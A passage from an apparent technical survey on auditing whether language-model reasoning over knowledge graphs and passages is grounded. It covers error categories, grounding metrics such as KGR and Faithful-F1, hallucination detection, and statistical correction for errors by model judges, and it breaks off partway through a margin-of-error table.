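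All ten systems answered at least 97% of the questions about clinical guidelines correctly. They did much worse with 365 real laboratory reports, where they had to recognise the clinical problem themselves. On average, they earned 77% of the points for identifying the relevant clinical information, but only 16.5% for matching it to evidence and 16% for recommendations. Matching evidence required a response to state the applicable rule and name a source for it. Every system scored higher for applying evidence than for matching it, so the systems probably often used a rule without citing it. The 16.5% is therefore a poor measure of what they knew, but it means that a physician reading the responses would often have had no source to check.

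Zhao and colleagues compared their automated grader with three physicians on 1,296 judgments. The grader's agreement with the physicians' majority was 0.930 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. Each physician's agreement with the other two averaged 0.904. Agreement was lowest for both the grader and the physicians on whether a response had applied evidence correctly. All the responses came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the grader may be less reliable on models that write differently.

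Scores also rose with length when the researchers asked two of the models for detailed rather than concise responses, which made the text three to four times as long. A longer response has more chances to meet the criteria, but also more room for unsupported claims, which this kind of score mostly doesn't measure.

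## How invalid and malformed steps arise

The scores in the previous sections measure how many steps fail, but not why. The remedy depends on the cause, such as stricter output rules for a missing separator or a better source for a missing fact.

### Five ways a path can fail

An auditor can sort failed knowledge-graph paths by running the tests below in order and recording the first one each path fails. The schema is the list of relation names the graph uses. The last example comes from a benchmark question, and the others are made up.

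| Failure | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Text that a program cannot parse | "people.person.parents people.person.children", with no separator | The program cannot split the text into steps |
| Relation that is not in the schema | people.person.son | The name is not on the graph's list of relations |
| Real relation that the entity lacks | people.person.parents, starting from Busch Stadium | The name is on the list, but the entity has no such link |
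| Broken link between steps | One triple ends at the Seattle Mariners and the next starts at the Oakland Athletics | Both triples are in the graph, but they do not connect |
| Valid path that answers another question | The language of a newspaper, when the question asks about the region where it circulates | Every lookup succeeds, but the relations do not match the question |

An auditor can also help show why a step failed by trying a small repair. If people.person.son fails but the closest real name, people.person.children, leads to a triple in the graph, only the name was wrong. Other repairs include adding a separator or reversing the direction of a link. The original steps should still count as failures, but it is useful to report how many a repair would fix.

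When an entity lacks a relation, checking other entities of the same type can help show whether the step is malformed or the graph is incomplete. No stadium has parents, so the path from Busch Stadium makes no sense. But if many people in the graph have a birthplace and one person does not, the graph is probably incomplete. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model correctly identified "majority party" as the relation it needed for a question about Australia, but the graph did not contain it. The paper's own system found a triple naming Anthony Albanese as prime minister, and the model supplied his party from memory. The answer was right, but the step about his party was not grounded in the graph.

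Broken links occur only when the model writes out the entities. *KG-TRACES* (Wu, Cai et al., 2025) trains a model to write both relation paths and paths of full triples. In one example, a triple runs from baseball's American League West to the Seattle Mariners, and the next runs from the Mariners to their mascot, Mariner Moose. If the second triple started at another team, the path would be disconnected even if that triple were true. With a relation path, a program fills in the entities, so the steps always connect.

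### Valid paths that answer another question

A lookup cannot detect a path that exists but does not fit the question. *Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) discusses a question about the language spoken in the region where the newspaper *Khorshid* circulates. The reference path goes from the newspaper to its circulation area, then to the languages spoken there. A shortcut goes directly from the newspaper to the language it is printed in. Both paths reach the expected answer, so checking the answer does not expose the shortcut either. GPT-4o, which another method uses to pick training paths, ranked the shortcut first.

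Gao and colleagues also measured how well different methods pick out the reference path when several paths reach a correct answer, using a sample of 200 such questions from each of two benchmarks. GPT-4o ranked the reference path first for 88.6% of the WebQSP questions but only 56.5% of the harder CWQ questions. Ranking paths by how closely their end points matched the answer key did worse, at 71.3% and 22.2%. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the path was the intended one, and an auditor who uses a language model to judge relevance should check its judgments on complex questions. But some of the other paths may be legitimate alternatives, so these figures probably understate how often the methods chose an acceptable path.

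A path can also stop too early. Asked who Demeter's siblings were, one model followed a sibling relation to two of Freebase's unnamed compound nodes, stopped one link short of the names, and answered with two internal identifiers, m.0gwhv5j and m.0j85m5t. Identifiers in place of names are a sign of this failure. The validity ratio does not detect it, because removing the last link from a valid path always leaves a valid path. *Deliberation on Priors* (2025) describes a system whose training data includes, as negative examples, paths deliberately shortened in this way and paths swapped between two entities in the same question. An auditor could test a checker on similarly corrupted paths.

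The same model wrote a second path, from Demeter to her parents and then to their children, which reached Hera, Poseidon, Hestia, Hades and Zeus. All five are Demeter's siblings in Greek mythology, but the answer key lists only Zeus, and Gao and colleagues call the path spurious. An auditor should check that the key is complete before recording a failure of this kind.

### Why models write links that do not exist

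A model that writes a whole path before any lookup has only the question and its training to work from, so it can't check which links leave each entity. The part of Freebase used for WebQSP and CWQ has 7,058 relation names but only about three triples per entity on average (8.3 million triples for 2.6 million entities), so most relation names would match no triple at most entities.

Training on paths from the graph teaches a model which sequences of relations are common, but it can't teach the model where every gap in the data is. Some of the graph's structure is also hard to guess from the question. For example, the question about Demeter doesn't indicate that Freebase puts an unnamed node between siblings. Each relation also has to apply to the entities that the previous one reached. The model hasn't seen those entities, so an early mistake can make a sensible later relation fail.

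Think-on-Graph instead has the model choose relations from a list. For a question about Canberra, a program first retrieves every relation linked to Canberra. The model chooses up to three, such as "capital of", "country" and "territory", and the program finds the entities they lead to. The model picks from those entities, and the process repeats. The model can therefore produce a made-up relation, or one that the entity lacks, only by miscopying the list. It can still choose an irrelevant relation or write its choice in a format that the program can't read.

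An experiment by Gao and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write relation paths, first by imitating paths from Freebase and then by reinforcement learning on its own paths. Without the imitation stage, answer F1 on WebQSP fell from 81.9 to 44.9. A model that hasn't learned the graph's relation names would likely do badly, but F1 was measured on the final answers, so it doesn't show how many paths were invalid.

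The evidence from an unfamiliar graph is weaker. Wu and colleagues tested their model on medical questions without training it on medical data. They had it write full triples instead of relation paths because it had never seen triples from the medical graph. With these triples, the average rating a language model gave its answers fell from 0.80 to 0.74. They suggest that the triples contained relations that fit medicine poorly. But paths retrieved from the medical graph also lowered the rating, to 0.75, so badly chosen or irrelevant paths may have been as much of a problem as invalid ones.

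### How often paths fail, and at which stage

Wu and colleagues had their model, based on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, write three relation paths per question. For 188 of the 1,628 WebQSP test questions and 1,153 of the 3,531 CWQ questions, a program could not follow any of the three. Gao and colleagues generated five paths per starting entity and examined every question whose answer was not fully correct. They counted a path error if no path matched the reference and a reasoning error if a path matched but GPT-4o still gave a wrong or incomplete answer. As shares of all test questions, the results are:

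| Outcome | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wu and colleagues: none of three paths could be followed | 11.5% | 32.7% |
| Gao and colleagues: imperfect answer, no path matched the reference | 12.8% | 22.2% |
| Gao and colleagues: imperfect answer although a path matched | 17.3% | 23.6% |

The first two rows measure different things, though their WebQSP results are similar. A path that a program can follow may still differ from the reference, as the path through Demeter's parents does. Only the first row measures whether paths exist in the graph. For that test, the program searched a smaller graph retrieved for each question, so some failures may come from triples missing from the smaller graph. The test also doesn't distinguish unreadable paths from unknown relations.

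Because one good path out of three was enough, 11.5% is the share of questions for which all three paths failed. The share of paths that failed could be anywhere from 11.5%, if no paths failed for the other questions, to about 70%, if two of the three failed for every other question. If paths failed independently, it would be about 49%. Difficult questions probably cause several paths to fail together, which would make the true share lower.

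The failure rate was almost three times as high on CWQ, whose questions need more links. Only 67.3% of CWQ questions had a path that could be followed, yet the system's top answer was correct for 65.6% of all CWQ questions. Unless nearly all the questions with such a path were answered correctly, the model must have answered some of the others from memory.

The last row of the table covers failures that occurred when a good path was available. They were slightly more common than path errors on both benchmarks, so fixing the paths alone would leave much of the problem. In some of these failures, the model listed only some of the correct answers. Others may be ungrounded statements. Wu and colleagues train their model to tag each claim as coming from the graph or from its own inference. In a sample of 300 questions whose responses contained both kinds of tag, a language model judged that the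 supplied paths supported 81.0% of the claims tagged as coming from the graph (1,414 of 1,745), which means the other 19% were mislabeled by that judgment. The rate may differ for other responses.

The final answer can also be in the wrong format. *Deliberation on Priors* sorts errors into path generation, path selection, reasoning and instruction-following. In one instruction-following error, the model answered "2008" where the answer key had "2008 World Cup". After the researchers added examples of the required format, the system's top answer on CWQ was correct about 1 percentage point more often. This kind of error does not make any reasoning step malformed, so an audit should count it separately.

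Tan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Paths-over-Graph*, report that stronger models refused less often and were better at extracting answers from correct paths, but made more format errors. They suggest that stronger models are more creative with the format, but did not test this explanation. A search program supplies the paths in their system, so the format errors are probably in the model's replies rather than in the paths. Format errors per question are a better basis for comparing models than format errors as a share of all errors, because the share would rise when other errors became rarer, even if format errors stayed just as frequent.

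### GRACE's categories for errors in text

A sentence has no schema to violate, so sorting errors in text requires a comparison of meanings. Pham and colleagues use four categories for chains about Wikipedia passages, all with examples from the benchmark:

| Grounding error | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness violation | No passage supports the claim | No passage gives the place where the director Mario Bava died. The model inferred Rome, partly because his film was Italian |
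| Contradiction | A passage states the opposite | The passage reports that the French won the Battle of Borodino, but the model named the Russians as winners |
| Confusion | The information is in a passage but belongs to something else | The model gave the Dutch term for a type of college, "hogeschool", as the Finnish term too |
| Evidence neglect | The model reports that information is missing when it is there | The model wrote that no passage dated the Circus Maximus, but one did |

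Evidence neglect also covers failing to track how something changes over the course of a passage. Another four categories apply to the logic questions:

| Inference error | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed reasoning | A condition or cause is turned around | A group must be united to influence legislation, but the model treated the inability to unite as the requirement |
| Wrong argument reading | The step misstates what the passage argues or claims | The model made Napoleon a member of the alliance that fought against him |
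| Rule violation | The step breaks a stated condition | The passage rules out Canada for Berto, but the model sent him there |
| Overreaching claim | The conclusion is stronger than the premises | "Almost all" advances in genetics raise ethical dilemmas, but the model concluded that every advance does |

The four categories available to annotators depend on the dataset. The Napoleon error comes from a logic question, so the annotators had to choose an inference category. In a chain about Wikipedia passages, the same mistake would probably count as confusion. The Borodino error is also partly an error of inference, because the model treated a statement that the Russian army had withstood the battle as evidence that it won. So the categories are better for comparing errors within one type of task than for deciding whether a model is worse at reading or at logic.

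### How 30,000 critiques became eight categories

Pham and colleagues derived the categories from descriptions of errors:

1. They collected every chain with a wrong answer from each of the ten models, plus 2,000 chains per model with a right answer.
2. Qwen3.5-27B checked each step against the passages, without a list of error types. For each faulty step it wrote a short description and up to three tags, such as "fabricated entity". It flagged more than 30,000 steps.
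3. A program turned each description into an embedding and grouped similar ones. It found 138 clusters and left 14% of the descriptions unassigned.
4. Qwen3.5-27B named the clusters, and the researchers merged those that shared a mechanism.

The clusters partly reflected subject matter. For example, mix-ups about family relationships and about places formed separate clusters, which the researchers merged into confusion. The logic errors, by contrast, had such generic descriptions ("the conclusion does not follow") that the program put 10,700 of them in a single cluster. The researchers had these errors described again by logical structure, which produced 53 smaller clusters, and then merged those into the four inference categories. The data shaped the categories, but there are eight because of how the researchers chose to merge the clusters.

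To test how much depended on the critic, Pham and colleagues had a second model, Gemma-4-31B, describe errors in the same steps. They assigned its descriptions to the existing categories, with these results:

| Category | Type of error | Qwen's critiques | Gemma's critiques | Change in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Confusion | Grounding | 47.2% | 44.2% | −3.0 |
| Groundedness violation | Grounding | 39.5% | 42.5% | +3.0 |
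| Evidence neglect | Grounding | 6.9% | 5.2% | −1.7 |
| Contradiction | Grounding | 5.4% | 6.1% | +0.7 |
| Reversed reasoning | Inference | 25.7% | 13.3% | −12.4 |
| Overreaching claim | Inference | 23.8% | 28.4% | +4.6 |
| Wrong argument reading | Inference | 21.7% | 25.7% | +4.0 |
| Rule violation | Inference | 27.4% | 26.2% | −1.2 |

The grounding shares barely changed, but the share of reversed reasoning fell by almost half. The researchers also repeated the whole process with Gemma and arrived at the same eight categories. This match supports the categories less than it appears to, because people again merged the clusters into categories. Almost two thirds of the new "wrong argument reading" category came from a cluster called "False Negative Context Claim", which sounds more like evidence neglect, so the category seems to have kept its name while its contents changed.

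In the human-labelled test set, groundedness violations were the most common grounding error, at 46.2%, which reverses the order of the top two grounding categories in the table. This may be because the test set consists of chains on which judges disagreed, and judges may agree more readily that a model swapped two names than that an inference went beyond the evidence. Overreaching claims and wrong argument readings each made up 34.4% of the inference errors. The critiques came from a sample weighted towards wrong answers, so neither set of shares measures how common each error is in ordinary use.

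### What the labels establish

Assigning an error category is harder than deciding whether a step is grounded. Annotators agreed less on categories (0.75) than on whether a step was faithful (0.82). GPT-5.4 had more trouble, scoring 78.5 for finding unfaithful steps but 58.4 for naming the category. A fine-tuned Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters was worse at finding them (68.6) but better at naming the category (64.8), so part of the difficulty is probably learning GRACE's conventions. An audit that uses a model judge to report how common each error category is should also have people label a sample.

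Even a correct label identifies only the visible error, not its cause. The label "groundedness violation" covers fabrications, facts from outside the passages and inferences that go too far. The steps about the location of Majstorović's club in Bromma and Mario Bava's death both have this label. The first added true facts, probably from memory. In the second, the model wrote that the passages did not give the place and then guessed. Better retrieval might fix the first error, while the second calls for a model that more readily leaves a question unanswered.

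Evidence neglect can also have several causes. The model may have overlooked a sentence in a long text, or failed to recognise that it answered the question. The passages for the Wikipedia questions are long enough to make the first explanation plausible, but an auditor can't confirm it from the label. To test it, the auditor could remove the irrelevant passages and rerun the question several times. If the error mostly disappears, the extra text probably contributed to it.

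The same applies to graphs, even though their tests are more exact. A lookup can establish that Freebase has no relation called people.person.son, but not whether the model got a real name wrong or made up a plausible one. Researchers can investigate by giving the model a list of the entity's actual relations and having it choose one. If it picks people.person.children, it probably had the right relation in the original step and only got the name wrong. If it picks something irrelevant, the original problem was probably more than a wrong name.

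## Measuring whether the answer came from the source or from the model's memory

Every step in a path can be valid even when the answer relies on the model's memory. Sun and colleagues give an example from Think-on-Graph (ToG), a method in which a model explores a knowledge graph one link at a time. The model was asked which state is home to the team whose fight song is "Renegade". ToG followed a link from "Renegade" to the Pittsburgh Steelers, and the model then answered "Pennsylvania". The path has a validity ratio of 100% and the answer is correct, but no retrieved triple places the Steelers in Pennsylvania.

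The fact missing from the retrieved triples may well be in Freebase, so the answer could pass a check against the whole graph. To find out where the answer came from, an auditor has to compare it with the triples the system retrieved for that question. Even a match does not establish process faithfulness, because the model may have learned the fact in training and produced it from memory.

### Overlap with the reference relations

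An early measure compares the relations in the explored paths with those in the reference query, the query that comes with the benchmark question. If $P$ is the set of relations the system explored and $S$ is the set in the reference query, then

$$\text{Overlap ratio} = \frac{|P \cap S|}{|S|}$$

The overlap ratio resembles the coverage ratio but leaves out the entities. For example, one question asks for the spring training stadium of the team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic. The reference query has three relations, one for the mascot and two for the training ground. ToG used the mascot relation and then sports.sports_team.arena_stadium, which is not in the reference query. Its overlap ratio is therefore 1/3, although it reached the expected answer, Bright House Field.

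Across three benchmarks, an average of 30% of ToG's correct answers had paths that matched the reference, and 21% had paths that shared no relation with it. Tan and colleagues used the same overlap ratio for their system, Paths-over-Graph, and found full overlap for about 60% of its correct answers on WebQSP.

A low ratio can mean that the model found another route through the graph rather than that it answered from memory. In the stadium example, though, the model may have used its own knowledge to decide that Bright House Field fitted the question, because the arena relation doesn't specify that a stadium is for spring training. A high ratio doesn't prove that the answer came from the graph, because the model can retrieve the right path and ignore it. A system can also raise the ratio by exploring more paths, since extra relations don't lower it.

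### The evidence behind Think-on-Graph's answers

Sun and colleagues also sorted ToG's correct answers by the evidence behind them. Roughly 20% relied on the model's memory alone, about 7% combined memory with the explored paths, as in the "Renegade" case, and the remaining 73% or so came from the paths. Some answers have no graph evidence because ToG prompts the model to answer from memory if it has not found enough information after three links.

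Tan and colleagues analyzed Paths-over-Graph in a similar way. In up to 14% of cases, the paths did not reach the answer and the model filled the gap from memory. In up to 9%, the model first predicted an answer and the system then looked for a path that confirmed it. The graph supports these last answers, but they first came from the model's memory.

The model may also have already known many of the answers that came from the paths. On WebQSP, ChatGPT answered 62.2% of questions correctly with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and 76.2% with ToG. It must therefore have answered at least 38.4% of the questions correctly with both methods, which is about half of ToG's correct answers. For these questions, the evidence analysis can establish that the paths contained the answer, but not that the model needed the paths.

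Questions are more informative when the source and the model's memory disagree. With the graph, the model called the Phillies' stadium Bright House Field, the outdated name in the triple. Without the graph, it gave a later name, Spectrum Field, so the triple almost certainly changed its answer. An auditor can look for such cases by asking every question with and without the source. This takes an extra run per question, and random variation between runs can also change an answer, so both versions are worth repeating.

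### Knowledge Grounded Rate

In the original version of the Knowledge Grounded Rate (KGR), an answer was either grounded or not. A weighted version from August 2026 has three levels. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, give each answer a weight that depends on how the system produced it:

| Origin of the answer | Weight |
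|---|---:|
| A query to the graph, with nothing added from memory | 1 |
| Partial results from the graph, completed from memory | 0.5 |
| The model's memory alone | 0 |

KGR is the average weight over all $N$ questions, including those with wrong answers:

$$\text{KGR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

If 5 of 10 answers come from the graph, 2 are mixed and 3 come from memory, KGR is 60%.

The three weights correspond to three branches of the researchers' own system, Compositional Chain-of-Relations (CCoR). In one of their examples, the question is which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar. CCoR first builds a relation path from the award to the winning actors and then to the directors. It then builds a second path from the directors to their nationality, which it uses to remove those who aren't American. If both paths succeed, the answer has a weight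 of 1. If only the first succeeds, the weight is 0.5, and the model relies on memory to filter the directors, so it might keep Tom Hooper, who is British. If the first path fails, the model answers the whole question from memory, and the weight is 0.

Faithful-F1 combines this rate with the accuracy of the answers:

$$\text{Faithful-F1} = \text{KGR} \times F_1$$

The table gives the results with GPT-4.1-mini. Plan-on-Graph is another system that explores the graph link by link. Liu and colleagues abbreviate it to PoG, but it is different from Paths-over-Graph.

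| Method | WebQSP F1 | WebQSP KGR | WebQSP Faithful-F1 | CWQ F1 | CWQ KGR | CWQ Faithful-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain of thought, no graph | 46.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ToG | 57.5 | 56.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| CCoR | 78.0 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

All three systems with graph access scored lower on CWQ, whose questions require more links and more often include conditions. The results with DeepSeek-V3.1 were similar, with CWQ scores of 28.6 for ToG, 35.8 for Plan-on-Graph and 74.2 for CCoR.

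A system can search the graph at length and still answer from memory, as happened with a CWQ question about which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. ToG called the model 32 times and Plan-on-Graph called it 30 times, but both then fell back on memory and answered "University of Washington". CCoR found eight teams linked to Robinson, used the fight song to select one, and gave the expected answer, Washington Huskies football, after six calls.

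### What the rate does and does not measure

KGR depends on which branch of a system produced the answer, not on how many steps are grounded, so it can be 0 even when many are. Chain-of-thought prompting always scores 0 because the model has no access to the graph. Yet in the audit by Nguyen and colleagues, about 36% of ChatGPT's chains on CWQ passed a check against Freebase, although ChatGPT also wrote them from memory.

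An answer can have a weight of 1 even when the query doesn't match the question. If CCoR dropped the word "American" and returned every director, the answer would still come entirely from the graph and so have a weight of 1. The model also chooses which relations to follow, and may use its own knowledge to do so.

The first two categories are harder to separate for other systems. In ToG, the model always writes the answer after reading the paths, so on a strict reading no answer would come from the graph alone and KGR could not exceed 50. ToG scored 56.5 on WebQSP, so at least 13% of its answers must have received full weight. Changing only the rule for sorting these answers could change ToG's score considerably.

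With the same weights, the shares in Sun and colleagues' earlier evidence analysis of ToG would give a KGR of about 77 (73 + 7/2), well above the 56.5 and 30.3 in the table. Their analysis covers only correct answers, which probably come from the graph more often than wrong ones do. They also used different models and included a third benchmark, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The score depends on the choice to give mixed answers a weight of 0.5, and it doesn't show how many answers were mixed. Plan-on-Graph's 37.1 on CWQ could mean that 37.1% of answers came entirely from the graph and the rest from memory, or that none came entirely from the graph and 74.2% were mixed. CCoR would still rank above Plan-on-Graph if mixed answers counted for nothing, because at least 38.2% of its answers must have come entirely from the graph, compared with at most 37.1% for Plan-on-Graph.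 If mixed answers counted in full, Plan-on-Graph could rank higher.

Liu and colleagues also ran CCoR without its second path, so the model checked all conditions from memory. KGR on CWQ fell by 19.3 points, from 69.1 to 49.8, while F1 fell by only 5.8 points. If the whole drop in KGR came from answers moving from full to half weight, this happened for about 39% of questions. In many of these cases, the model's memory was apparently a fair substitute for the graph, but a reader could no longer trace the result to a triple.

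A stronger model can raise KGR because it fails less often at building the paths. On 500 CWQ questions with explicit conditions, CCoR's KGR rose from 61.9 with GPT-4.1-mini to 77.3 with GPT-5.4-mini, while F1 rose from 62.3 to 65.1. Comparisons between systems should therefore use the same model.

### A problem with Faithful-F1

Faithful-F1 multiplies two averages, so it can't be used to tell how many answers were both grounded and correct. Suppose a system answers two questions, the first from the graph but incorrectly, and the second from memory but correctly. KGR and F1 are both 0.5, so Faithful-F1 is 0.25, although neither answer is both grounded and correct. Faithful-F1 would also be 0.25 if one answer were grounded and correct and the other were ungrounded and incorrect.

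Multiplying the weight and the F1 score for each question, and then averaging, avoids this:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the F1 score for question $i$. This gives 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The published averages limit what this corrected score could be. It can't exceed either KGR or F1, and it can't be lower than their sum minus 1:

| System | Benchmark | Faithful-F1 | Possible range of the corrected score |
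|---|---|---:|---:|
| Plan-on-Graph | WebQSP | 40.5 | 27.3 to 63.3 |
| CCoR | WebQSP | 70.5 | 68.4 to 78.0 |
| Plan-on-Graph | CWQ | 15.7 | 0 to 37.1 |
| CCoR | CWQ | 39.9 | 26.9 to 57.8 |

CCoR's lead on WebQSP is secure, but on CWQ the ranges overlap. The averages alone don't prove that it leads there too, though it probably does, since answers from the graph are likely to be right more often than answers from memory.

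Publishing the counts behind the score would be better still. A table with the three origins as rows, and correct and incorrect answers as columns, would let readers choose their own weights. It would also show how accurate the system is when it answers from memory, which matters when deciding whether it should refuse to answer in those cases.

### Tags for the origin of each step

KGR assigns one weight to a whole answer. KG-TRACES, the system by Wu and colleagues, instead tags each step as retrieved or inferred, so a reader can see which parts of a response to check.

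A larger model, Qwen-72B-Instruct, generated the training data. Given each question, its correct answer and a set of possibly useful paths, the model wrote tagged reasoning and also tagged whether each path helped to reach the answer. People checked 150 of these examples and judged the reasoning sound in 86% of those from WebQSP and 83% of those from CWQ, but this check did not test the tags separately.

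The judge in Wu and colleagues' test of 300 responses, GPT6-Sol, did not see the tags. It found support in the supplied paths for 81.0% of the claims tagged as retrieved but only 26.0% of those tagged as inferred:

| Judge's verdict | Tagged as retrieved | Tagged as inferred | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supported by the paths | 1,414 | 212 | 1,626 |
| Not supported | 331 | 602 | 933 |
| Total | 1,745 | 814 | 2,559 |

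If the judge's verdicts are correct, the model tagged 79% of claims correctly. It tagged 68% of claims as retrieved, and the judge found support for 64%. These totals are close because the two kinds of error partly cancel out, so the tags gave a reasonable estimate of the overall share of supported claims in these responses.

The tags are less dependable for individual claims. Of the 933 unsupported claims, 35% were tagged as retrieved facts. This error is more harmful than tagging a supported claim as inferred, because a reader is likely to skip checking a claim tagged as retrieved. An inferred tag on a supported claim only causes an unnecessary check, and it may not be an error if the model deduced the claim from the paths.

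The tags did not make the answers more accurate. With paths retrieved from the graph, the top answer was correct slightly more often without tags than with them (88.1% vs. 87.1% of questions on WebQSP, and 68.1% vs. 65.6% on CWQ). The reason to use tags is to help people check a response, and how well they do that depends on how often they are right.

### Answers that depart from the retrieved triples

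A model can be given the right triples and still not follow them. In *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a question about a business conference sponsored by the company PLS Inc. The retrieved triples listed MarketMakers as sponsored by PLS Inc and as a business conference. The model instead chose Dealmakers Expo, another event with the same sponsor, because it "sounds like a business-focused event". The triples supported the sponsor, but the model guessed the type of event from its name.

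In this June 2026 study, annotators labelled responses from ToG, Readi and StructGPT, which gives the model functions for querying structured data. The questions came from WebQSP, GrailQA and QALD-10, a benchmark based on the Wikidata knowledge graph. On average, 29.65% of responses contained a hallucination.

That figure counts responses in which annotators found any factual statement that was unsupported or contradicted by either the retrieved triples or objective facts. A response could therefore count because the model added something from memory or because it faithfully repeated an outdated triple. For example, "Bright House Field" came straight from the graph but would count as a hallucination because it conflicts with objective facts. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often models depart from correct triples. An auditor who wants that rate should first confirm that the triples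 were sufficient to answer the question, then label conflicts with them separately.

Tan and colleagues have a narrower category for this failure, the answer generation error, in which the path is accurate but the model extracts the wrong answer from it. Stronger models made fewer of these errors. The responses in the June study appear to come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, so current frontier models may depart from their triples less often.

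Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier, LUCID, to detect hallucinated responses. It combines the structure of the retrieved triples with the model's attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input influences how the model processes the output. Over nine combinations of system and benchmark, it classified an average of 73% of responses correctly. Labelling every response as clean would be almost as accurate, since about 70% had no hallucination. LUCID was more useful for ranking. Given one hallucinated and one clean response, it rated the hallucinated one as riskier about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could help an auditor decide which responses to read first, provided the model's attention scores are available.

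## Sampling, judge error and reporting

The raw count from an audit can be far from the figure the auditor should publish. Suppose an auditor asks a model 250 random questions from a benchmark, to be answered using the documents supplied with each one. The model declines to answer 10 questions and ignores the required format in 40 responses, leaving 200 chains with 640 steps in total. A judge passes 480 of these steps, or 75%.

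To measure the judge's error rates, people label another 220 steps, drawn at random from a large pool of other chains by the same model on the same benchmark. The judge accepts 133 of the 140 steps they label as grounded (95%) and 32 of the 80 they label as ungrounded (40%).

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Let $\theta$ be the true share of grounded steps and $p$ the share that the judge passes. Let $a$ be the share of grounded steps that it accepts, and $b$ the share of ungrounded steps that it accepts. Every passed step is either a grounded step that the judge rightly accepted or an ungrounded one that it wrongly accepted, so

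$$p = a\theta + b(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - b}{a - b} = \frac{0.75 - 0.40}{0.95 - 0.40} \approx 0.64$$

The estimated true rate is therefore 64%, which corresponds to these counts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grounded | 387 | 20 | 407 |
| Ungrounded | 93 | 140 | 233 |
| Total | 480 | 160 | 640 |

The correction applies only to the total. About 93 of the 480 passed steps are still ungrounded, and the formula can't identify them.

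The standard source for this correction is Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which concerns medical tests. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026), Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give an example in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. They also point out that the formula can give impossible values. If the judge in the invented audit had passed only 30% of the steps, the estimate would be −18%, a sign that the error rates do not fit the sample.

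*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) applies the formula to language-model judges and shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. With the error rates above, the raw figure is too high for any model whose true rate is below 89%, and a true difference of 10 points between two models appears as 5.5.

### Which steps people should label

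The 220 steps have to be a random sample, or the auditor has to correct for how they were chosen. Suppose people labelled 110 steps that the judge passed and 110 that it failed. About 89 of the passed steps and 14 of the failed ones would be grounded. The judge would appear to accept 86% of grounded steps and only 18% of ungrounded ones, and the formula would give 83% instead of 64%. Weighting each labelled step by how common its verdict is among all the judged steps would fix this. For a similar reason, an auditor can't use a judge's error rates from GRACE, since Pham and colleagues chose its test chains because judges disagreed on them.

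The labelled steps should also come from the model under audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates widened that deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's, so one set of error rates could not fit both.

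### Why 640 steps count as about 386

Steps from one chain tend to succeed or fail together. A model that misreads a passage in the first step may build on that mistake in the second, and a gap in the source can make several steps fail. A second step from the same chain therefore adds less information than a step from a different chain.

The design effect measures this loss. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the usual approximation, where $B$ is the average number of steps per chain and $\rho$ is the correlation between steps in the same chain:

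$$\text{Design effect} = 1 + \rho(B - 1)$$

The invented audit has 3.2 steps per chain. If the correlation is 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 0.3 \times 2.2 = 1.66$, so the 640 steps carry as much information as $640/1.66 \approx 386$ independent ones. The loss is much greater for long chains. If the 640 steps came from 13 chains of about 50 steps each, they would carry only as much information as about 41 independent steps. It is therefore usually better to audit more chains than more steps from each chain.

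Correlation between outputs can reduce the effective sample size even more in real evaluations. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individuals, collected 2,400 outputs, 20 for each prompt. Because the correlation within prompts was 0.258, they provided about as much information as 407 independent outputs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage. Asking the same judge about each step several times also adds less information than the number of verdicts suggests, because repeated verdicts are correlated, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) discusses.

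### The margin of error

The margin for the corrected rate has three sources: the sample of judged steps, and the two error rates, which are themselves estimates. Adapting Rogan and Gladen's variance formula to clustered steps gives a 95% margin of

$$\frac{1.96}{a - b}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \theta^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{m_0}}$$

Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 386, $m_1$ is the 140 grounded steps that people labelled, and $m_0$ is the 80 ungrounded ones. The table builds up to this margin and compares it with two alternatives:

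| Method | Estimate | Margin in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw rate, treating steps as independent | 75% | ±3.4 |
| Raw rate, allowing for clustering | 75% | ±4.3 |
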